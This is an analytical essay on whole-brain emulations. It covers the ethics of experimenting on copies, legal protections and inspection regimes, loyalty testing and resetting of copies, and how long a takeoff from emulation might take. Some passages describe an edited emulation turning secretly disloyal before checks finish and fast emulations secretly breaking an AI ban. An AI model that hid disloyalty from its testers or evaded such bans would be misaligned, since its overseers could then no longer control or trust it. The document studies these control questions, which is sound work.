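In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company gets her working by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles a dream or psychosis, and it becomes coherent after about another million. Then the company tests her goals by deceiving her, for instance by letting her believe she has escaped. Whenever the company dislikes a choice she makes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years, which take just under two years on the company's computers.

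The company wants to make Emma safe and useful, not cleverer than people, but it uses the methods of blind modification. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which it probably wrongs her, including destruction, suffering, deception and confinement. They reject the excuse that deleting copies is self-defence, because the early Emmas were too confused to threaten anybody and the company knowingly created any danger the later ones posed. Saving backups would not solve the problem, because somebody would have to guarantee that nobody ever destroyed them. The company also cannot make up for one copy's suffering by giving another a pleasant life, just as a thief cannot make amends by giving a present to a stranger.

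They also doubt that Emma could validly consent. She cannot consent to the process that gives her the ability to consent, and she cannot be well informed while the company is deceiving her. Because her mind keeps changing, her consent at one stage may not hold at the next. A scanned engineer is in a better position, since she is a competent adult before the first experiment. She could even agree in advance to some deception, as patients do when they join a placebo-controlled trial. But she still cannot know what her altered copies will want. If the first emulations combine data from many brains, as Schons expects, they will be more like Emma, with no earlier self who could have volunteered.

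The problem remains even if we are unsure whether emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad argue that experiments on Emma would need a justification even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as a person's. At those odds, a company testing a million copies for a subjective year each would be equivalent, on average, to 10,000 years of experiments on people.

A company might argue that if it held back, a less scrupulous rival would get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that every company can use this argument, which creates the race that the companies fear. They want developers to delay creating such minds until they have resolved these problems, though they do not claim that ethical treatment is impossible.

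Bostrom and Shulman agree that consent is necessary but not always sufficient. They tentatively propose that nobody should put a digital mind to work without its informed consent if it can give it. They also warn that one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass, because employers would want such workers. Shulman's 2010 superorganisms come close to this, though he was predicting them rather than recommending them. The two also say that people should try to avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

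That last rule might not slow a well-run project much, because gentler edits can also give better results, and the edits most likely to make a copy miserable are often the least worth trying.

### Laws and black markets

Without new laws, emulations may have no legal protection at all. A writer at io9 warned that a successful human emulation might count as a non-person that others could edit destructively, and proposed rights for conscious emulations, including a right not to be experimented upon and a right of full access to one's own source code. The first would stop a company from forcing edits on its emulated engineer. The second would help her study her own brain, so a law that protected emulations could also speed up some research.

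In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In a passage quoted by Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he wrote that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse. He also suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. The analogy would permit many experiments on emulated mice, since laboratories experiment on living mice every day. It would permit very few on emulated people, because no ethics committee would approve brain surgery on a million healthy volunteers if the surgeons expected to injure nearly all of them.

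Bostrom thought that laws might restrict work on emulations but that competition could lead governments to repeal them. The rules he and Shulman have since proposed would be intrusive. Someone could create, imprison and mistreat a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone noticing, so they think society may need something like child protection services for digital minds, with the power to inspect privately owned computers. An inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then forgets everything else it saw.

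In a passage he added to the 2008 debate, Hanson doubted that bans would work. Unless enforcement was global and draconian, he wrote, the wealth to be made from cheap artificial workers would quickly create a "sprawling, unruly black market". Early on, though, a large programme would be hard to hide. On Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate, one emulation at human speed would need about a thousand of today's AI chips, so a million copies would need a billion. Thirty copies would need only about 30,000, which several companies already own. Inspectors could therefore stop the largest searches much more easily than a small one.

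Superorganisms might make bans easier to enforce. Shulman suggested that rival countries could send joint inspection teams of copies loyal to each side, then return the inspectors to a saved state so that they took no military secrets home. With enough hardware, there could be as many inspectors as other residents. He recognised that the same power could support a permanent tyranny.

### Upgrades that change what she wants

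An emulation might refuse a legal, painless upgrade that was certain to make her cleverer if it might also change what she cares about. Similarly, a person might refuse a pill that doubled her memory if it had a one in ten chance of making her stop caring about her children. The engineer making the upgrade might also worry because the altered copy would be more capable than she is and could soon outnumber her by copying itself.

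Shulman proposed to deal with this by testing and resetting copies. The company would thoroughly check the loyalties of one saved version and make every working copy from it. Each copy would work for a short time, and a fresh one would replace her before experience could change her values. In the 2008 debate he added that earlier versions should test how learning and modification affected later ones, so that no copy would judge the changes to herself.

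Resetting should work well against slow drift. Yudkowsky feared that emulations who seemed nice at first would all slowly go insane in the same way, but a copy who runs for only a week has little time for that. Resetting helps much less with an upgrade. If an edit improves the engineer's judgement but also makes her indifferent to other people, restoring the saved state removes both changes. To keep only the better judgement, the company would have to separate the two effects, and in a tangled brain that takes the kind of understanding that blind modification was supposed to make unnecessary.

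Testing would also miss some changes. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of letting a harmful change in values through, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 rounds is 63 per cent, and the altered version would then help to judge later rounds. If the company instead asked the original engineer to judge every round, she would be assessing people who were further ahead of her in intelligence each time and could work out what she hoped to hear.

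The people in charge of an emulation may be as worried about its self-improvement as the emulation is. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company enhances Emma's memory and speed but deliberately limits her ability to improve herself or change her values. Bradley and Saad count these limits among the ways the company wrongs her, but they also think that letting her abilities grow without limit would be risky even if her goals seemed good. A cautious company might therefore forbid the same improvements that would be difficult according to the opacity argument.

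Less cautious companies would go ahead, and Shulman feared that competition between them could eventually produce a population whose lives earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless. He thought that emulations who foresaw this would try to agree on limits first, and that humans could help by choosing benevolent people to scan. When Shulman described cartels of loyal copies in 2008, Hanson asked him whether he had ever watched twins fight, because he doubted that copies would stay united for long.

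## How long would the slowdown last?

Estimates of how long emulations would stay near the human level run from a month to decades. Most come from general ideas about economic growth and research, because nobody has tried to improve an emulated brain.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives the most detailed estimate. He describes a world in which emulations do nearly all the work and the economy doubles about every month. He guesses that this era may last only a year or two, "after which something even stranger may follow". He told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that he did not know what would follow.

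Hanson gets this figure by extending a pattern from three eras so far, in which people lived by foraging, farming and industry. Each era had larger communities and faster growth than the one before, but a similar total number of people. If the pattern continues, according to the outline of *The Age of Em*, the next era will have an economy that doubles in less than a month and will end within a year or two. But Hanson counts about 20 billion births since 1750 and between 50 and 100 billion during the farming era. With totals that differ this much, the pattern can hardly show whether the next era would last one year or five.

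The typical emulation in Hanson's book runs a thousand times faster than a person, so it would live through two thousand subjective years in a two-year era. Hanson still expects almost all of these minds to stay near the range of human variation. The gains he describes come mostly from copying. Employers would choose the thousand or so people best suited to the work, train one copy and duplicate it, and replace a depressed or lovesick worker with an earlier version of herself. After perhaps a subjective century, a worker's mind would become too inflexible for the job, and she would retire and run at a slower speed.

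In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson speculates that emulations might invent a better language for expressing and manipulating brain states around the middle of their era, which could let them make deeper changes to their minds. In a two-year era, that would be after about a thousand subjective years. He calls the idea crude, since he infers it from only three past eras.

This timetable is very slow for so much thinking. If ten billion emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, together they would live through ten trillion subjective years each calendar year, over a thousand times as many as everyone alive today. If Hanson meant this as a firm prediction, he would have to assume that minds are extraordinarily hard to improve. But he describes the scenario as a simple baseline and expects the real future to be stranger, so it is weak evidence about how long improvement would take.

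The "year or two" also leaves out the time before emulations dominate the economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson expects a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy would double every few months. He expects another transition within a year or two after that. If the first transition began with the first useful emulations, the second would come about 11 or 12 years after them.

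| Estimate | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman's question, 2008 | A million fast copies start work | They have built a superhuman AI by hand | A month |
| Hanson, 2008 | Emulations speed up the economy | Growth speeds up again or reaches its limits | A few years |
| Hanson, *The Age of Em* | Emulations dominate the economy | Something stranger follows | A year or two |
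| Hanson, later post | The economy begins to change | The next transition begins | 11 or 12 years |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI exists | An AI surpasses every human | Decades |

These estimates are hard to compare because they cover periods that begin and end with different events. None of them is an estimate of how long it would take to improve an emulated brain. That depends on how many experiments the work needs, how long each one lasts and how fast the emulations run.

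### Two hundred rounds of tests

Suppose a company needs 200 successive rounds of blind modification, each with 1,000 copies, to take its emulated engineer well beyond the best human minds. The number of rounds is invented, because nobody knows how much each round would improve the engineer.

If each round of tests lasts one subjective month, the whole programme takes almost 17 years at human speed and six days at a thousand times that speed. If the company extends each round to five subjective years to catch slow failures, the programme takes a thousand years at human speed and one year at a thousand times that speed.

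If emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, a year-long slowdown would give emulated researchers a thousand years to make a new technology safe, while a government would have only one year to write new laws. Salamon makes this point about an arms race. She says the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the nuclear bomb, and that a similar lead in emulation would amount to four thousand years at that speed.

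Speeding up the copies does not reduce the total computing required. In the five-year version, the company has to simulate a million years of life, which is 200 rounds of 1,000 copies for five years each. To finish in one calendar year, it needs enough hardware to run a million emulations at human speed. If it used that hardware to run a million copies at human speed instead, the programme would still take a thousand years, because each round starts from the results of the previous one.

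That is about a billion of today's AI chips, many times more than exist. Even if evolution strategies let the company use 30 copies per round instead of 1,000, it would need about 30 million chips.

The company could also save time by overlapping its tests. It could choose each new template after a month and keep the previous ones running for five years as a check. If a check revealed a fault, the company would go back to the template before it and lose the 60 rounds it had completed since. If one round in a hundred introduced a fault that only the long check could detect, the programme would take about 32 subjective years, including the last check, instead of a thousand. If one round in ten did, it would take about 130.

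Starting the next edit before the last one has been fully checked only works if an undetected mistake would do little harm in the meantime. If an edit makes the engineer secretly disloyal, she may act against the company before it finishes a five-year check. A law that required every check to finish before the next edit would lengthen the slowdown to a thousand years again.

### How fast would the first emulations run?

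The most generous assumption in these calculations is that emulations would think a thousand times faster than people. In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Miller guessed that the first emulation might need ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one. At the speed of the Fudan University simulation, an emulation would need two minutes to do the same.

Emulations would presumably get faster as computers improved. Suppose they start at $v_0$ times human speed, and their speed doubles every $D$ years. A programme that needs $S$ subjective years of successive tests then takes

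$$t = D\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S \ln 2}{v_0 D}\right)$$

calendar years. The table uses a doubling time of two years, roughly the traditional pace of Moore's law.

| Speed of the copies | 200 one-month rounds | 200 five-year rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always human speed | 17 years | 1,000 years |
| Always a thousand times human speed | 6 days | 1 year |
| Human speed at first, then doubling every two years | 5.5 years | 17 years |
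| 1/120 of human speed at first, then doubling every two years | 19 years | 31 years |

If hardware improves steadily, the programme takes between five and 31 years, even though one kind of test lasts sixty times as long as the other. Most of the work happens near the end, when the copies are fastest. In the case shown in the bottom row, the company would complete less than one of its 200 five-year rounds in the first fifteen years.

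The logarithm also limits how much delay opacity can cause. If brains were so opaque that the company needed 2,000 one-month rounds instead of 200, the time in either of the last two rows would grow by only six or seven years. If the speed doubled every four years instead of every two, the 31 years would become 57. So the most important assumption is how quickly emulations get faster. This holds only if some number of rounds is enough, because running emulations faster would not help a company whose edits never improved the engineer.

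Computers may not keep improving at that pace, and thousandfold speed would be hard to reach even with unlimited money. Detailed brain simulations often update each neuron every tenth of a millisecond. At a thousand times human speed, each update would have to finish in 100 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 30 metres. Thousands of chips could not all exchange messages that often over today's networks.

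The slowness of the brain's own signals helps somewhat here. In Ye's fly model, every signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive. If that were also the shortest delay between two chips in an emulation, the chips would have 1.8 microseconds to exchange each message at a thousand times biological speed. That might be feasible on purpose-built hardware. Connections with shorter delays would have to stay on the same chip.

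Some tests would also depend on the physical world. At a thousandfold speed, an hour-long chemical reaction would feel to the engineer like a six-week wait. Hanson calculates that a robot body that felt natural at that speed would be two millimetres tall, so she could not easily test her ability to build a bridge by building one. The company would have to rely on simulated projects, which would leave out whatever the programmers did not know.

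### Researchers who leave their own brains alone

Emulated researchers could avoid all these tests by building a better AI instead of improving themselves. Salamon calls emulation "not a stable state" for this reason. She argues that if human researchers can design general AI, emulated ones can design it faster. Emulation therefore leads, in her view, either to general AI or to a world that has somehow stopped research permanently.

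Shulman's month-long project was of this kind. He also asked Hanson to consider a million copies of von Neumann, then a billion, then a trillion, and wondered how many people of that ability had ever worked on AI. Skilled thought is the main input to AI that people write by hand.

Today's developers depend much more on computing. If a training run takes three months, researchers who think a thousand times faster than people must wait 250 subjective years for the result. They might need fewer runs because they could plan each one better, but they would still need some.

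Salamon mentions a related effect. Emulations would speed up along with computers, so computers would not seem to them to get any faster. A researcher who ran at a thousand times human speed would find her computers a thousand times slower than a human colleague would. Salamon counts this as an advantage because she thinks it would make it easier for emulations to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

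Emulated researchers would also compete with AI for chips. A company that used a thousand chips to run one emulated researcher at human speed could not use those chips to train an AI, and hiring a human researcher would cost far less. Emulations would therefore contribute little to AI research until somebody made them much cheaper to run, perhaps through the savings Shulman described.

If AI research depends on many small advances in other fields, as Hanson's view of innovation suggests, it might speed up only as fast as the whole economy. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Suppose designed AI would take another 150 years at today's pace, or ten doublings. If the emulation economy doubled every month, those ten doublings would take ten months. But Hanson expects much of that growth to come from making more emulations, which adds workers but not ideas. If half the growth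 came from this, designed AI would take twenty months, about as long as he expects the era to last.

This calculation depends heavily on how far away designed AI is when emulations appear. Some people found 150 years defensible when Hanson published the book in 2016, but AI has improved so much since then that few would assume it now. If human researchers were only ten years away from designed AI, emulations could finish the work in less than a month on the same assumptions, or in about six weeks if half the growth came from copying.

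Research could also speed up more than the rest of the economy if companies put most of their emulations to work on AI, though with diminishing returns, probably. If progress rises with the square root of effort, for example, a thousand times as much effort would finish 150 years of work in about five years, and a million times as much would finish it in eight weeks. Those figures ignore the wait for training runs, which may be the stricter limit.

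### The second transition

Bostrom also thinks designed AI would follow emulation. Eth (2017) reports and answers his argument in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Bostrom argues that designed AI will eventually be more powerful than emulations, so people will have to go through the dangerous transition to it sooner or later. They face two transitions if they develop emulation first, but may face only one if they start with designed AI, because emulations would no longer be powerful enough to threaten anyone.

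Eth accepts that the second transition would probably come, and he expects it to be much riskier than the first. But he thinks emulations would handle it better than we would, because they could think faster and a careful project could choose able, ethical people to emulate.

| Route | How people would build it | What they would need most | Speed of takeoff, according to Eth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed AI | Programmers devise the algorithms | AI research and hardware | Could be very fast |
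| Neuromorphic AI | Researchers borrow some of the brain's principles | A conceptual understanding of the brain | No separate estimate |
| Emulation | Researchers copy one person's brain | Detailed knowledge of brain cells, and more hardware | Unlikely to be nearly as fast |

Eth expects a slower takeoff from emulation because the brain is messy and because its architecture limits what it can become. The first reason is the opacity argument, but the second would apply even if scientists understood every synapse. He gives no figures for either, and he agrees that emulations could modify themselves more than biological people can.

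His comparison also shows a weakness in Hanson's timetable. Before an emulation economy can settle down, emulations must become cheaper than human workers and then take over most jobs. Eth points out that the timetable also requires that nobody develop designed or neuromorphic AI in the meantime, even though emulations would be working on both. If the first emulations ran slower than humans for ten or twenty years, ordinary AI researchers would also have those years to develop either kind first.

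Emulated researchers might not want to build a designed AI, because it could take their jobs and they might worry that it would be dangerous. Eth thinks emulations might coordinate better than people to prevent an unsafe AI, but he also warns that fierce economic competition could make companies neglect safety. A firm whose emulations refused to do the work could lose to one whose emulations agreed, unless an effective law prohibited the work.

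If emulated brains did build such an AI, opacity would have slowed their own improvement without making takeoff much slower. The emulated engineer could be as clever as she was on the day of her scan, while the AI she had helped create became far cleverer than her.

### When an emulation stops being one

Neuromorphic AI might grow out of the emulations themselves. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, opens by claiming that emulations would be easy to change and so would soon be replaced. An employer who could alter a brain would make it more focused and connect it directly to other software. After enough changes, it would no longer resemble any human brain. The writer concludes that the result would be an economy of "neuromorphic computing resources" rather than emulations.

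Engineers could make any neuron in an emulation fire at any moment and set the number of receptors on each cell, even to levels that never occur in nature. They might use this to change what the emulation finds pleasant. They might also remove parts of the brain that a job does not need, since people often keep most of their abilities after a small stroke.

But the argument assumes that engineers could make the brain think better, and none of these examples shows that they could. Altering a brain is easy if the result does not matter. Changing what an engineer enjoys may get more work out of her, and removing her sense of smell may save some computing. The writer admits that nobody has ever added a new section to an existing brain, and asks readers for evidence on both sides.

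A fast link to other software is the most promising of these changes, because engineers already know how to improve the software. Suppose a company connects its engineer to an AI that suggests designs for her to choose from. As the AI improves, the pair can improve too, without any change to her brain. Eventually the AI may do so much of the thinking that she only slows it down, and the company then has a reason to disconnect her.

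The answer also depends on what counts as an emulation. If people stop calling a mind an emulation once engineers have reorganised it, emulations can never become much better than human, however quickly their descendants improve. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. The first emulations Schons expects would combine data from many brains, so they might start out partway from emulation to neuromorphic AI.

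### Help for AI before the first emulation

Work on emulation could also produce neuromorphic AI before anyone finishes an emulation. Salamon says that emulation mainly needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that all three would also speed up brain-like AI. By Eth's account, Bostrom thought it might be better to promote designed AI even if emulation were safer, because people trying to build emulations might get neuromorphic AI instead, which he considered more dangerous than either.

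Opponents of emulation research argue that researchers will be able to emulate a piece of cortex or a small animal's brain long before anyone can emulate a whole person. They worry that an AI company could take an accurate model of a mouse's cortex, enlarge it a thousandfold and train it on the company's own data. The company would not need the parts of the brain that make people recognisably human, such as the circuits for compassion, and those may be among the hardest to copy.

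Missing data would make this more likely. If researchers cannot measure how a neuron changes over several days, they may use machine learning to find a rule that makes the model work. But many rules could make a model capable without making it human, so each gap they fill this way would take the model further from the person and closer to an ordinary AI.

Defenders of brain mapping reply that AI companies would learn little from a complete wiring diagram that they could not learn already. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, which seems to use much the same circuitry throughout, so a map of one small piece may already contain most of what a designer could use. A designer would also want to know how a brain learns, but a wiring diagram shows only what it has learned at one moment. Others add that AI companies are making rapid progress anyway, so a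 little help from neuroscience would hardly matter.

The slowdown would be long only if people could copy a brain without learning much about how it works. In that case, researchers would have few principles to pass on to AI companies before the emulation ran. If they need to understand a lot to build one, neuromorphic AI will probably come first, and any emulation they then build will be much less opaque.

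Even then, a company could use an opaque part without understanding it. For example, it could connect an accurate emulation of a human cortex to an artificial network and train the two together. That would again be blind modification, but the company would not have to preserve anyone's memories or sanity, and the law might not count the result as a person.

### If AI arrives first

Emulation may well come too late for any of these sequences to happen. Schons expects a human emulation in the late 2040s if all goes well, and many AI researchers expect human-level AI before then. In that case, ordinary AI could help to build the first emulation, rather than emulations helping to build AI.

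Such an AI could correct errors in brain maps and design better neuron models almost at once. But it would still have to prepare and image more than a litre of tissue, and the chemical preparation alone takes weeks. To learn how neurons change over time, it would probably also need to experiment on laboratory-grown cells, and the cells can take one to three months to mature.

It would also be sensible to emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain, in case the scan missed something important. Six months for the whole project would be very optimistic even for a superhuman AI, and a year or more seems more likely.

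Once the emulation was running, the AI could take over the reverse engineering. It could follow a thought cell by cell, invent theories and test them on copies, without the limits on human attention that make circuit tracing slow. Premise 3 would then depend on how quickly a superhuman AI can understand a brain, and the history of neuroscience is very little evidence of that.

The AI would also have less reason to care about the answer. By then it would already be smarter than the person being scanned, and any computer that could run her emulation could probably run many copies of the AI. Even if the emulation took twenty years to become superhuman, that would not slow takeoff, which would have happened without it.

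The delay would matter more if countries had agreed to stop improving AI once it reached roughly human level. They might allow emulation to continue because they trusted human minds more than artificial ones. The number of test rounds and the speed of the copies would then affect how soon anything superhuman existed. The strength of the ban would also matter, because fast emulations would be very capable AI researchers, and a few of them might be able to break it in secret.

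Without such a ban, opacity would mostly matter to the emulations themselves. Someone who had uploaded her mind hoping to keep up with AI might have to wait for an upgrade she could trust. Testing an upgraded copy for ten subjective years, to catch failures that develop slowly, would take ten years at human speed but less than four days at a thousand times that speed. An AI that understood her brain well enough could predict the result, so she wouldn't have to wait for the test.
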